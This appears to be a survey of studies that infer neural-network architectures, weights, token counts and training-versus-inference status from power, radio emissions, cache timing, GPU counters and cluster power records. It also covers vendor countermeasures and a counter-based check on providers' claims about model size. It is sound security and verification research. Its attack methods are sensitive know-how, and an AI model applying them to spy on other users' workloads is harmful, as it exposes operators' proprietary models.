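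Labelling radio recordings is slow because the antenna isn't synchronised with the GPU. Xiao and colleagues noticed that the cleaned radio signal closely follows the GPU's memory traffic, which NVIDIA's software can log automatically along with the layer labels. They therefore trained ModelSpy first on memory logs from 2,300 networks and then on radio recordings from 260. They tested it on another 260 networks with up to 152 layers. None of the test networks were used in training, but the training and test sets drew on the same families, including AlexNet, VGG, ResNet and the language model BERT.

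The observer doesn't need to know the network's input or batch size, but every layer type and setting has to appear somewhere in the training data. ModelSpy would struggle to recover filters with an even width, for example, because its training data included none.

### What the 97.6% measures

ModelSpy's headline accuracy is the share of time steps given the right layer label. It averaged 97.6% across the five GPUs, with the antenna one metre away and a classifier trained on the same GPU model. Layers that take longer to run contain more time steps, so they count for more. The recovered layer sequences needed corrections amounting to 14% of their length on average, ranging from about 5% for variants of AlexNet to 20% for ResNet-101. Maia and colleagues' sequences needed corrections of about 12% on average, with slightly lower label accuracy, but they tested different networks. ModelSpy's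 accuracy on layer settings averaged 94.0%, but was only 78.3% for LSTM layers.

Xiao and colleagues also tested Maia and colleagues' method on the radio recordings made for ModelSpy. It labelled 87.1% of time steps correctly, and its sequences needed corrections amounting to 49% of their length. ModelSpy's label accuracy was about ten percentage points higher, and its sequences needed less than a third as many corrections. However, ModelSpy had an advantage because it could also learn from the extra memory logs. Without them its accuracy was 92.5%, so the logs account for about half of the accuracy gap.

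The next table gives results under harder conditions. Except in the last two rows, the figures come from an RTX 3060 Ti and a sample of 100 test networks.

| Condition | Time steps labelled correctly | Layer settings correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clear line of sight | 97.1% | 88.4% |
| Behind a concrete wall | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Busy Wi-Fi access point 1 m away | 88.4% | 80.7% |
| Antenna 5 m away | 86.7% | 81.7% |
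| Antenna 7 m away | 42.3% | Not stated |
| Trained on PyTorch, tested on TensorFlow | 66.9% | 65.3% |
| Different GPU, same generation (RTX 30 series) | 91.6% | 84.1% |
| Different GPU, different generation | 70.5% | 67.7% |

Walls made little difference, and moving the Wi-Fi access point to two metres away brought accuracy back to 96.6%. Performance fell sharply beyond five metres. Unfamiliar software reduced accuracy more than a distance of five metres did, because PyTorch and TensorFlow, two common deep-learning libraries, can run the same layer differently. Training on both libraries raised accuracy on TensorFlow to 95.0%.

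An observer a few metres away can therefore recover much of a network's structure if they can prepare for the right GPU and software, but they do much worse if they have to guess the GPU generation. Xiao and colleagues mention a preliminary test in which a dish antenna worked from more than 10 metres, but give no accuracy for it.

### Recovering weights and counting tokens

Weights are much harder to recover than layers, since the observer has to detect how the signal changes with individual numbers. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extended the correlation method from microcontrollers to two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. A GPU computes a convolution in stages, each adding the contribution of one or a few weights. The researchers worked out the order of these stages from the GPU's machine code so that they could attack one weight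 at a time.

The researchers removed the heat sinks and, on the Jetson Nano, placed a probe between two capacitors near the chip. On that device, they recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNetB0, an image classifier, using up to 20 million recordings. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) reports around 15 million recordings over ten days. On the Orin Nano, they recovered 316 parameters using up to 3 million recordings. In both cases, the observer already knew the architecture.

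After the recordings were ready, computing each 16-bit weight took about six minutes. EfficientNetB0 has 5.3 million parameters, so at that rate the whole network would take about 60 years, although many machines could share the work. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources for a full extraction but that a well-funded company or state would have them.

In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked Tensor Cores, the parts of a GPU that specialise in matrix multiplication and perform most of the computation in language models. GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and several threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs at the same moment. Predicting the combined signal of these threads worked better than predicting the signal of a single thread. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small network on the Orin Nano, with roughly 100,000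 to 300,000 recordings per attack. To isolate one weight at a time, they had to choose inputs that were mostly zero.

They then pointed an antenna at an RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, from 100 centimetres away and through glass. This time they tuned the receiver to the GPU's core clock because they expected its signal to carry more detail about individual numbers, although the memory clock's signal was much stronger. They assumed that the observer knew the first seven weights in each of three matrices and tried to find the eighth, out of 5,106 possible values.

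After 2 million recordings, the right value ranked first for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. The researchers conclude that the signal leaks information about weights at this distance, but that exploiting the leak isn't yet practical.

Other properties of the language model were much easier to detect. The signal clearly showed each token's pass through the network, so an observer could count the tokens. Larger batches made the passes longer, though not in proportion to batch size.

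### Training, several GPUs and several jobs

The studies by Maia, Liang, Xiao and their colleagues recorded only inference, as did the three studies on weights and edge GPUs. Maia and colleagues suggest that their method could work during training if the observer isolated the forward passes, but they did not test this. These accuracy figures therefore don't show whether a cable sensor or antenna could tell training from inference. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson later worked on that task with current probes.

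The test setups also had little in common with large clusters. Maia and colleagues recorded one GPU in a workstation that contained several. They found no interference as long as the power cables were more than seven millimetres apart, but gave no accuracy figures. Radio signals are harder to keep separate because one antenna picks up every GPU nearby. Xiao and colleagues recorded one GPU at a time. They note that large language models often run across several GPUs, each handling different layers. They suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but leave this for future work. None of the antenna tests included a datacentre GPU.

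Only Maia and colleagues measured how other work running on the GPU affects accuracy. They trained their classifier on clean signals from a GTX 1080, then gradually increased the load from a background job while the target network ran. Light background use had little effect, but accuracy dropped once the background job used about 35% of the GPU and fell below 50% when it used 45–50%. The target network used between 10% and 45%. They discuss background work as a possible countermeasure, but ordinary sharing of a GPU could have the same effect. They did not test whether a classifier trained on signals that included background work would be more accurate.

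## Programs that watch from inside the same machine

A probe or antenna has to be close to the chip, but a program on the same computer needs no equipment, and its owner can be anywhere. Cloud companies often rent one machine to several customers at once, and *Veiled Pathways* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues) estimates that several dozen jobs may share the GPUs in a training cluster. In most of these studies, the observer is another customer with an ordinary user account.

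### How one program delays another

Operating systems and drivers stop programs from reading each other's data, but the programs still use the same hardware. They often share a cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. Suppose an observer's program runs alongside a neural network, reads one item thousands of times a second and times each read. While the network is idle, every read is fast. When the network starts a layer that handles a lot of data, that data pushes the observer's item out of the cache, so the next read has to go to main memory and takes longer.

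Two programs that compete for a resource slow each other down, which is called contention. The slow reads continue for as long as the layer runs and become rarer during layers that use less memory. The delays therefore rise and fall with the layers, much as a power trace does, and a classifier can learn their pattern in the same way.

Some attacks rely on fast reads instead. Computers usually keep a single copy of a software library in memory, even if several programs use it. In a technique called Flush+Reload, the observer's program removes one of the library's functions from the cache, waits briefly, and times how long it takes to reload. If the neighbour called the function in the meantime, the function is already back in the cache and loads quickly.

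### From reload times to a layer label

In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) used Flush+Reload on TensorFlow. They searched the library's code for functions that run once for every layer of a given type, then monitored those functions while a network made predictions.

In this invented example, the observer's program monitors three functions. The times are in processor cycles, and a time under 150 means the network has just called the function.

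| Check | Convolution function | ReLU function | Merge function | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **72** | 251 | 248 | Convolution |
| 2 | 246 | **69** | 253 | ReLU |
| 3 | **70** | 249 | 250 | Convolution |
| 4 | 252 | **74** | 247 | ReLU |
| 5 | **71** | 250 | 252 | Convolution |
| 6 | 249 | 247 | **73** | Merge |
| 7 | 251 | **70** | 249 | ReLU |

A merge adds the outputs of two layers. ResNets consist mostly of two standard types of block, one with three convolutions before the merge and one with four, so these seven checks show a block with three. If the whole recording contains an opening convolution, four blocks with four convolutions and twelve blocks with three, the network has 53 convolutions, which matches ResNet50.

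Real recordings have gaps because another program may push a function out of the cache before the observer checks it, or the network may call the function during the check. In the ResNet50 recording that Hong and colleagues print, one block begins with a ReLU because the convolution before it is missing. The observer can infer the missing convolution because ResNet blocks follow a regular pattern, but couldn't rely on such a pattern in an unusual design.

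The counts from a single query were off by an average of 2.3 for ResNet50, which has about 170 operations of the monitored types, and by 1.1 for VGG19, which has 62.

### How well cache activity identified 13 networks

Hong and colleagues recorded 13 image classifiers 50 times each and trained decision trees on the counts. A decision tree sorts recordings into classes using a series of yes-or-no tests. They trained on four fifths of the recordings and tested on the rest, repeating this until every recording had been in a test set (five-fold cross-validation).

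| Task | Candidates | Best tree | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the network | 13 | 100% | 90.5% |
| Name its family | 5 | 100% | 99.4% |
| Name the VGG variant | 2 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Name the ResNet variant | 3 | 100% | 99.0% |
| Name the DenseNet variant | 3 | 100% | 98.7% |
| Name the Inception variant | 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Name the MobileNet variant | 2 | 100% | 100% |

The paper emphasises the 100% figures, but the averages are a better guide because an observer can't know in advance which tree will be most accurate. Random guessing would identify the right network about 8% of the time. The 90.5% figure may also understate how much an observer can learn from the counts. An observer who identified the family first and then the variant would be right about 98% of the time if the average accuracies still held.

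These results all come from a closed-world test on one computer with one version of TensorFlow. Hong and colleagues argue that the counts don't depend on the machine, so an observer could train the classifier elsewhere. The observer needs only an ordinary user account on the victim's machine and the same copy of the library, and doesn't have to query the network.

The victim was running inference in these tests. TensorFlow calls one of the monitored functions only during training, and an attacker can count the calls to find how many layers are being trained. The same method could therefore distinguish training from inference, although Hong and colleagues give no accuracy for that.

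A program on the same machine cannot recover a model's weights, because TensorFlow multiplies matrices the same way whatever numbers they contain. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers who design processors, concludes that no existing side channel scales to recovering the parameters of models with billions of weights.

Unlike most early studies, this one also tested countermeasures. Flush+Reload shows that a function was called but not which program called it, so Hong and colleagues ran a tiny decoy network alongside ResNet50. Errors in the counts rose from about 3 to between 1,282 and 2,211, while predictions took 33–47% longer. They also added extra layers and alternative paths to three of ResNet50's 16 blocks, which raised the errors to about 29 and made predictions 34% slower. In both tests, the observer used the same method as before. An observer who knew about the decoy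 might try to subtract its calls, though the operator could keep changing the decoy to prevent this.

### Matrix sizes and processor power

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2020) shows that an attacker can infer the size of each layer, which a layer count doesn't give, by monitoring the library that multiplies matrices. The library divides large matrices into blocks of a fixed size, so the number of blocks reveals the dimensions of the matrix and therefore the size of the layer. According to Hong and colleagues, an early version of this attack reduced the possible architectures within a given network design from 10³⁵ to 16.

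That result is a shortlist of 16 candidates, so it can't be compared directly with a percentage. An observer would still have to choose among them, for example by training each one. The observer's program again needs no special privileges, but the victim must do its arithmetic on the processor whose cache both programs share. Hong and colleagues add that activation and pooling layers are hard to recognise this way because they don't multiply matrices. Their own attack monitors the part of TensorFlow that assigns the work, so they expect it to succeed even if a GPU does the arithmetic.

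*DeepTheft* (Gao, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) recovers a network's sequence of layers and their settings from the running count that Intel processors keep of the energy they have used. Software can read this count about 1,000 times a second. The researchers tested thousands of networks from known families while the networks were making predictions. They report 99.75% accuracy for the sequence of layers, measured by how many corrections the recovered sequence needed, and an average F1 of 99.6% for the layers' settings, with common settings weighted more heavily.

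A thousand readings a second, far fewer than the cable sensor's 47,000, was enough here partly because a general-purpose processor runs each layer much more slowly than a GPU.

### Reading a neighbour through GPU counters

NVIDIA's profiling tools let a program read performance counters only for its own kernels, but those counters still leak information about other programs. If another program's kernels fill the cache, the observer's kernels find less of their own data there, and their counters record the misses.

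*Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) extended a 2018 attack that used this leak. The victim was training a small neural network from a set of benchmark programs, and the observer tried to find the number of neurons in its input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536. The observer's program launched short kernels one after another, each using the cache and arithmetic units in various ways, and read the counters after each one. A classifier then used the average, spread and shape of the readings from 100 kernels. Memory and cache counters were among the most useful.

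The best classifier had a precision of 88.6%, a detection rate of 86.3% and an F1 of 86.6%. It had only ten recordings of each size, all from a GeForce GTX 745, a budget graphics card. The researchers call the attack a proof of concept. It recovers one number from one simple network, not the network's full architecture.

The two programs don't have to run at the same moment. GPUs often switch rapidly between programs, and Naghibijouybari and colleagues found that the other program's kernel affects the counter readings for the observer's next kernel. In *Leaky DNN*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used the overhead of this switching to recover a network's layers and settings. The network was being trained during the attack, which is unusual in this field. They interpreted the counter readings with LSTM networks, as Maia and colleagues did with the signal from the power cable.

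*DeepSniffer* (Hu, Liang et al., 2020) reconstructed a network's layers from each kernel's running time and how much memory it read and wrote. Measuring these in someone else's program usually requires a tap on the memory bus or privileged access to the counters. In one test, images altered to fool the victim's network succeeded 75.9% of the time when the attacker had recovered its architecture, compared with 14.6–25.5% otherwise. This shows that the reconstruction is useful to an attacker, but doesn't measure how many layers it gets right.

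Counters also have defensive uses. For example, Rahman and Tajdari mention a 2019 study that used them to find covert cryptomining.

### What changed when vendors restricted access

Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA, which published a security advisory. NVIDIA's drivers now reserve the GPU's counters for administrators by default. Linux similarly restricted access to Intel's energy readings in 2020, so an attack like DeepTheft now needs administrator rights unless the machine's owner has relaxed that restriction.

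Naghibijouybari and colleagues had suggested the milder remedy of letting programs read the GPU's counters and memory use less often or less precisely. They tested this on a related attack that identifies, from the GPU's memory use, which of 50 websites someone is visiting. Limiting the observer to two readings a second still left the attack's precision at around 40%. Rounding the readings to the nearest 8 megabytes reduced it to about 7%. They expected a similar effect on the neural network attack but didn't test it.

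Some readings remained available to ordinary users. Miao and colleagues built side channels from NVML readings, such as how busy the GPU's video encoder is, and reported their findings to NVIDIA in February 2024. These side channels reveal video work rather than the structure of a neural network. To learn about networks, attackers without administrator rights have mostly gone back to measuring delays, since any program can time its own instructions.

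### Shared and partitioned GPUs

NVIDIA offers two ways for programs to run side by side on a GPU. Multi-Process Service (MPS) gives each program a share of the cores and memory, but Miao and colleagues note that the programs still share the caches, memory bandwidth and scheduling hardware. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which NVIDIA introduced with the A100 datacentre chip, physically divides the hardware so that each partition has its own cores, section of cache and channels to memory.

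Nazaraliyev, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Not so Refreshing* that a memory security feature leaks information under MPS. Repeatedly accessing the same rows of a memory chip can corrupt neighbouring rows, and attackers have used this to take control of computers. To prevent this, newer chips count the accesses to each section, or bank, and pause to refresh the rows at risk when the count gets too high. Every program that uses the bank has to wait, so the length of the waits reveals how heavily another program is using it.

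Nazaraliyev and colleagues timed accesses to 64 banks, turned the delays into a greyscale image and used an image classifier to identify which of 20 programs was running. The F1 score was 88.6% on an RTX 3080 and 95.4% on an RTX 3070 Ti. The observer needed no administrator rights. However, the programs were short benchmarks and samples, such as a matrix multiplication on Tensor Cores, rather than complete neural networks. The researchers suggest that MIG might prevent this leak, since each partition would have its own memory controller.

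MIG partitions also leak information. Miao and colleagues found that they still share the PCIe bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the computer. NVIDIA promises to isolate the cache but not this bus. In *Behind Bars*, Gu, Levine and colleagues showed that activity in one partition of an H100 can slow memory reads in another.

The leak comes from memory barriers, instructions that force earlier memory operations to finish before later ones begin. A GPU issues them whenever a program launches a kernel, and the barriers slow one type of read in the other partitions by about 0.7%. The timing of these reads is steady enough for an observer to detect the delay. Ordinary reads slow down by a similar amount, but their timing varies too much for an observer to rely on a single measurement.

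A single run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launched about 19,000 kernels. Because kernels take different amounts of time to finish, the intervals between launches form a pattern that depends on the model's design.

Gu and colleagues recorded 20 language models 300 times each, with different prompts. They measured the delay every 0.2 milliseconds for three seconds. The F1 averaged 94.3% in five-fold cross-validation, compared with 5% accuracy for guessing. The observer was an ordinary user who shared no data with the victim.

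The trace also shows the two phases of inference. Kernels take longer in prefill than in decode, so launches are further apart and the delays are weaker. The length of the decode phase gave the exact token count of GPT-Neo's answers of 30 to 100 tokens 97.4% of the time. Prompt length was harder to estimate for some models, such as Llama 3.2 1B, which finishes prefill too quickly.

These results depend on the hardware and on how the victim uses it. The attack also worked on an H200, but not on the older A100 and A30, where launching a kernel doesn't trigger a barrier. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim processes a fixed number of requests at a time, probably one, because they expect people to use small partitions for personal work. A busy commercial service processes a varying number of requests together, which would alter the pattern of launches. The test was also closed-world, and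 every trace came from the same GPU system.

Gu and colleagues propose that the operator could hide its launches by running a second program that issues barriers at random from another partition. Neither of these studies of shared GPUs tried to distinguish training from inference.

### Using counters to check a provider's claims

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same counters to help a customer or an inspector check a company's claims about the size of its model. A company that sells access to a large language model could save money by secretly running a smaller one. If a rule limited model size, it might instead run a larger one than it declared.

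A model's size determines how much work its matrix multiplications involve. Multiplying a batch of b inputs by a table of d × m weights takes

2 × b × d × m

operations, or two for each weight and input. If b is 4, d is 1,024 and m is 4,096, that is about 34 million operations. With 16-bit weights, the GPU also has to load about 8.4 million bytes. Counters record such totals for each kernel, which limits the possible sizes of the layers without revealing the weights or the users' text.

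sept-usc's *Wave*, the public repository of code and data for the study, describes how the check works. The software searches for a model that would break the company's claim but still fit the counter readings. If it finds one, the claim fails. The tests use claimed limits that are 25% below or above the model's real size. The table shows what this means for a limit of 8 billion parameters, a figure chosen for illustration.

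| Company's claim | Real size | Correct verdict | A wrong verdict is a |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 8 billion | 10.7 billion | Claim holds | False positive |
| At least 8 billion | 6.4 billion | Claim fails | False negative |
| At most 8 billion | 6.4 billion | Claim holds | False positive |
| At most 8 billion | 10.7 billion | Claim fails | False negative |

These are fairly large gaps. A company that ran a model 5% smaller than it claimed would be much harder to catch, and the tests don't cover such a case.

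For minimum sizes, Xu and colleagues tested several configurations of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen on an RTX 4090, an RTX 5080 and an H100. For maximum sizes, they added an evasion strategy in which the company splits a large layer into several smaller multiplications, so that each kernel looks like part of a smaller model. The data for this test cover 14 cases with the same layer sizes: one without splitting, three with every layer split and ten with one to five randomly chosen layers split. This test goes further than most of the studies above, in which the operator doesn't try to hide the workload, but 14 variations on one design are a small sample.

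The repository's documentation defines the errors but doesn't give their rates. Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy, using 24 counters for each kernel. They describe its task as separating families of inference workload, while the repository describes a check on a size limit. The same accuracy would be more impressive for separating families, because guessing succeeds more often on a yes-or-no check than on a choice among several families. Rahman and Tajdari also warn against comparing the figure directly with their own results, because their detector separates training from other work.

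Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's overhead at 1,200–5,300%, so a one-second query would take between 13 and 54 seconds. The repository includes a script that measures this slowdown, both for a single timing counter and for the full set. They attribute the slowdown to Nsight Compute, the NVIDIA profiler that Wave relies on, which engineers normally use to debug individual kernels. Their own detector avoids the slowdown by reading NVML telemetry instead.

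With that much overhead, an inspector could check only occasional queries. But a company that noticed the slowdown could switch to the model it had declared until the check was over. With full control of the machine, it could also reset or forge the counters on current GPUs.

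## Power and usage records from working clusters

A profiler that makes each query more than ten times slower is impractical to leave running. Operators of large clusters already keep coarser records to plan electricity and cooling and to find wasted hardware. A cluster consists of many computers, or nodes, often with several GPUs each. Its records may cover a single GPU, a node or a rack of nodes.

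Researchers have tried to recognise programs from power and usage records. In most of these studies, they ran the programs themselves so that they would know which program produced each record. Only a study of the Summit supercomputer classified jobs that ordinary users had submitted.

### Naming 26 networks on an MIT cluster

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), Tang, Chen and colleagues published labelled recordings of 3,430 jobs they ran on a cluster whose GPU nodes each hold two NVIDIA V100s. Each job trained one of 26 networks, and the challenge was to identify the network from the recordings. There were no inference jobs, so the scores don't show whether the recordings could distinguish training from inference.

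| Family | Versions to tell apart | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net (marks regions of an image) | 9 | 1,431 |
| VGG (classifies images) | 3 | 560 |
| Inception (classifies images) | 2 | 484 |
| ResNet (classifies images) | 6 | 464 |
| BERT and DistilBERT (process language) | 2 | 361 |
| Graph networks (process linked data, such as molecules) | 4 | 131 |

Each recording covers one GPU for about a minute, with nine readings a second of seven signals: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, free memory, two temperatures, and power draw. Many jobs used several GPUs, so the 3,430 jobs produced more than 17,000 recordings. Tang and colleagues trained their classifiers on four fifths of the recordings and tested them on the rest. They repeated the test with the first minute of each job, the middle minute, and minutes chosen at random.

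| Classifier | First minute | Middle minute | Random minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest on covariances | 81.8% | 93.0% | 90.0–90.9% |
| Random forest on compressed readings | 83.2% | 89.8% | 85.6–86.7% |
| LSTM network | 82.6% | 92.1% | 90.8% |

A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees. The most accurate one used only 28 numbers for each recording: the variance of each of the seven signals and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far two signals rise and fall together. Shuffling the readings in time would not change these numbers, so the best score did not depend on the rhythm of the training steps. The classifier recognised networks by the levels of the signals and the relations between them, which would probably change on another type of GPU.

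Of the classifiers that Tang and colleagues compared across the three positions, all but one did worst on the first minute. They suggest that jobs spend this time loading and preparing data, which looks much the same whatever network follows. An observer can avoid the problem by waiting, unless the job is short.

The 93% is harder to interpret because the classes differ in size and Tang and colleagues report only overall accuracy. Four of the 26 classes are graph networks, which together account for less than 4% of the jobs. If every job had used the same number of GPUs, a classifier that recognised all the other networks but never a graph network would score about 96%. On the other hand, nine of the classes are versions of U-Net, and confusing two of them wouldn't matter to an observer who only wanted to know the family.

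Tang and colleagues also do not state whether they kept each job's recordings together when they divided the data into training and test sets. GPUs that work on the same job produce similar recordings, so if they split the recordings at random, the classifier had already seen a near copy of many of the test recordings. A stricter test would hold out whole jobs. They offered their scores as a baseline for others to beat.

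### Power signatures of scientific programs

Four studies used power alone to classify jobs, mostly scientific calculations on ordinary processors. *Phase Recognition from Power Traces of HPC Workloads* (Granados, Probst and colleagues, 2016) divided long traces into phases. (HPC stands for high-performance computing.) *Catch Me If You Can* (Copos and Peisert, 2020) looked for misuse of a cluster, such as cryptocurrency mining. *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, 2021) adapted Copos and Peisert's method for a single server. *Profiling and Modeling of Power Characteristics of Leadership-Scale HPC System Workloads* (Karimi, Sattar and colleagues, 2024) sorted a year of jobs from the Summit supercomputer.

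| Measuring point | Readings | What the classifier had to recognise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall socket of a desktop computer | 1 a second | 21 programs, in sequences of five | 78% of readings assigned to the right program |
| One meter for a rack of 36 nodes | 120 a second | 10 programs | F1 from 0.06 to 1.00, average 0.73 |
| Power supplies of one server | 200 a second | 6 programs | Macro-F1 of 0.98 or 0.85 |
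| Every node of Summit | 1 every 10 seconds | 119 groups of jobs | 86% accuracy |

Granados and colleagues wanted to recognise new combinations of known programs. Their software first marks every point where the trace might pass from one program to another. It then treats the stretch between any two marks as a possible phase and asks a random forest which program ran there. Each possible phase gets the score

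length × (certainty + similarity) / 2

Certainty is the share of decision trees that voted for the chosen program. Similarity measures how closely the stretch resembles that program's nearest recording in the training data. The software keeps the set of phases that covers the whole trace and has the highest total.

In an invented example, a 100-second trace has a mark at 60 seconds. Treated as a single phase, the trace gets a certainty of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.4, for a score of 45. The first 60 seconds alone get 0.9 and 0.8, for a score of 51, and the last 40 seconds get 0.7 for both, for a score of 28. The two phases total 79, which is higher than 45, so the software splits the trace.

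In the real tests, the software marked 99% of the true boundaries to within three seconds, but only 39% of its marks were true boundaries, and the rest had to be removed using the scores. The tests were easier than real use would be, because Granados and colleagues joined separate recordings that each began and ended with idle time. They did not test programs that ran without a break or programs missing from the training data.

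Copos and Peisert recorded 12 programs 50 times each and excluded two whose runs were too short. Their classifier labelled each recording in eight-second segments. Three programs scored a perfect F1 and three more scored between 0.89 and 0.95. The classifier often confused two others, CG and EP, and labelled parts of most programs as IS, a sorting program. EP draws almost constant power, so its recordings have few distinguishing features. The abstract's figures of up to 97% precision and 95% recall therefore describe the easier programs. Copos and Peisert say they did not consider users who try to avoid detection.

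Köhler and colleagues also included CG, EP and IS among their six test programs, but reached a macro-F1 of 0.98. Their meter covered one machine instead of 36, and each run lasted about five minutes, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. The score fell to 0.85 when they used another version of the programs and varied the number of parallel processes, choices that users of a real cluster make routinely.

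Karimi and colleagues had no reliable labels for users' jobs on Summit, so they created their own from the power data. They described each job's power trace with 186 features, compressed these to ten numbers, and used an algorithm to group jobs with similar numbers. From about 200,000 jobs, they kept 119 groups containing about 60,000 jobs, discarding groups that were too small or too mixed. They then trained a classifier to predict a job's group from the same ten numbers, so its accuracy measures how well it recovers these groups rather than how well it identifies what users were running.

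The 86% accuracy measures how well a fast classifier reproduces the groups assigned by a slow method. Jobs are grouped by their pattern of power use, such as high and steady, so two unrelated programs can belong to the same group.

This study included two tests that most others lack, one of which ran the classifier on jobs from after the training period. After training on nine months of data, it placed 92% of the next month's jobs in the right group, but only 49% of those from the next three months. After training on 11 months of data, it placed 58% of the following month's jobs correctly. These figures cover only jobs that belonged to a known group, so new types of job don't explain the decline.

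The other test measured how well the classifier could detect jobs that belonged to no known group. The classifier rejected any job whose features lay too far from the centre of every group, and it identified unfamiliar jobs with 82–91% accuracy. An inspector would need this ability, because a classifier that must choose among known workloads will pick one even for a workload that nobody has recorded before.

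### Training and inference in measured power

Cloud companies studied the difference between training and inference because it affects how many servers they can install. In *POLCA* (2023), Patel, Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft asked whether a company could install more servers than its power supply could support if they all peaked at once. According to Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure*, POLCA found about 3% spare power in training clusters and about 21% in inference clusters. GPUs training a model together peak together, while inference servers peak at different times, so POLCA could fit about 30% more servers into an inference cluster.

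The researchers' slides for a later version, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (2024), show the power use of eight A100 GPUs during fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Power rises and falls with each training step, and its peaks often exceed the amount allocated.

Vercellino and colleagues measured newer nodes, each with four H100 GPUs. They recorded the power of the processors and GPUs ten times a second while fine-tuning the language model Llama 2 70B on 2 to 16 nodes. Loading the model and data and preparing the GPUs took about the first three minutes, so a one-minute window from the start of such a job would contain no training. Once training began, power fluctuated rapidly as the GPUs alternated between computing and exchanging data.

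Power patterns during training can also differ greatly between models. When Vercellino and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on 16 nodes, power ranged from about 12 to 48 kilowatts. The widest swings came when the job paused training to generate test images, which is inference. A classifier could therefore reasonably label parts of a training job as inference.

In one test, a single node ran inference with Llama 3 70B. Power rose with the number of requests and levelled off near 2.8 kilowatts at 25 prompts a second, with occasional sudden drops. The node's processors and GPUs are rated at 3.5 kilowatts in total. An observer can therefore learn little from a busy inference server's average power except that the server is busy.

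*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents power traces from 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs on four types of NVIDIA GPU, with a reading from each GPU every tenth of a second. In the fine-tuning traces, the power pattern repeats with each step, and power drops almost to the idle level whenever the job saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's current state. These drops don't occur during steady inference.

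But inference can also produce a regular power cycle. If a server always handles the same number of requests at once, they tend to start together and finish at similar times before the next batch begins, so power rises and falls about once per batch. A detector that looked only for a regular cycle could mistake this for training.

Checkpoint drops aren't a certain sign of training either, because an inference server's power also drops when no requests arrive. Wang and colleagues found that the timing of requests affected the power trace more than any other factor. Irregular requests widened the usual range of power from about 20 watts to about 1,100 watts and made the sharpest changes about twenty times as steep. Timing might still help a classifier tell checkpoints from gaps between requests, because checkpoints usually come at regular intervals, unlike users' requests.

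Neither Vercellino nor Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to do so. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang and colleagues recorded the two kinds of work with different software. The fine-tuning traces contain instantaneous power, while the main inference traces contain a running average that smooths out brief peaks. A classifier trained on these traces could therefore score well by recognising the smoothing instead of the type of work.

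Many of these jobs also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. The optimiser then has far fewer weights to update, so the dip in power that marks the update is probably shorter. A detector tuned on full training might miss it.

### From one device to a cluster

Several jobs may share a meter on a cluster. Copos and Peisert simulated this by combining recordings of other programs with that of the program they wanted to find. Average accuracy fell as they added more, but the effect varied widely between programs. They could still identify MINIFE, a demanding program, with about 93% precision and recall among ten others, whereas SP, which had scored 0.89 alone, became much harder to find. A large training job on a shared meter might similarly be easier to identify than a small one.

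Adding recordings together is reasonable for their rack, since each node ran only one job at a time and the power of separate nodes adds up. Köhler and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for jobs on the same machine, which change each other's behaviour by competing for the processor and memory. They left simultaneous jobs to future work. None of these studies tested a classifier on several real jobs measured by a single meter.

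Cluster records also have fewer readings per second than laboratory ones. If a training step lasts one second, a ten-second average covers ten steps and comes out almost the same every time. This hides the individual steps, although longer events such as start-up and checkpoints may remain visible. Karimi and colleagues' records from Summit were this coarse. Copos and Peisert suspected that taking more than 120 readings a second would improve their results, but neither they nor the others compared the same recordings at several sampling rates.

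A larger cluster can make training easier to see, because its GPUs work in step. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, describe the large power swings that result in jobs on tens of thousands of GPUs. Suppose that the power of each node fluctuates with a standard deviation of σ. For N nodes, the standard deviation of the total is

N × σ if they fluctuate together, or √N × σ if they fluctuate independently.

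If the power draw of one node has standard deviation σ, the total for 16 nodes has a standard deviation of 16σ when the nodes are synchronised and 4σ when they are independent. Average power grows 16-fold in both cases. Relative to the average, the swings are therefore as large as a single node's when the nodes are synchronised, and a quarter as large when they are independent.

Vercellino and colleagues found that the standard deviation of power grew in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 16 nodes with 64 GPUs, for Llama 2 and Stable Diffusion. This is consistent with power fluctuations being synchronised across nodes. But they calculated it over whole runs, including start-up and pauses for evaluation, so it doesn't show how closely the individual steps lined up. They ran inference on only one node, so they didn't measure how its fluctuations add up across nodes. Their results for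 whole facilities come from a simulation.

GPUs running inference don't always draw power independently of one another, either. When Wang and colleagues split a language model across several GPUs in a node, the GPUs' power rose and fell together, so fluctuations should average out only between separate copies of a model. POLCA's figures suggest this happens in large inference clusters, though they describe spare power rather than detector accuracy.

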